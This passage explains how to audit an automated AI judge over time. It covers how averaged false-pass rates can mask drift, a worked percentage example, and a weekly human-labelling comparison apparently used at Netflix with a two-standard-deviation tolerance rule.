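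The method assumes that human labels are correct and that the stream of answers is stable. Gao and colleagues ensured stability in their tests by drawing answers at random from a fixed collection, but a working system changes. Suppose the false-pass share is 8.75% for ten weeks and then 15% for two. The average over the twelve weeks is only 9.8%, so the interval may barely reflect the jump. The auditor should start a new interval after every known change and test the judge on a fixed set of labelled answers to detect unannounced changes to it.

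Separate weekly samples are simpler and reveal sudden changes sooner. At Netflix, at least three people label each of about 300 explanations a week. The team compares the judge with the majority label and investigates if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This rule is lenient when the raters' scores vary widely. If three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75% of the bad explanations, a judge that catches 65% is still acceptable.

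Netflix tests the judge on each week's labels before adding them to the tuning data, so each sample is new to the judge. These aren't audit labels, because the raters and the judge follow the same company guidelines, and revising the guidelines changes the standard for both. Even so, reading the explanations revealed problems that the agreement figures did not, including borderline cases whose outcome depended on how confidently an explanation was worded.
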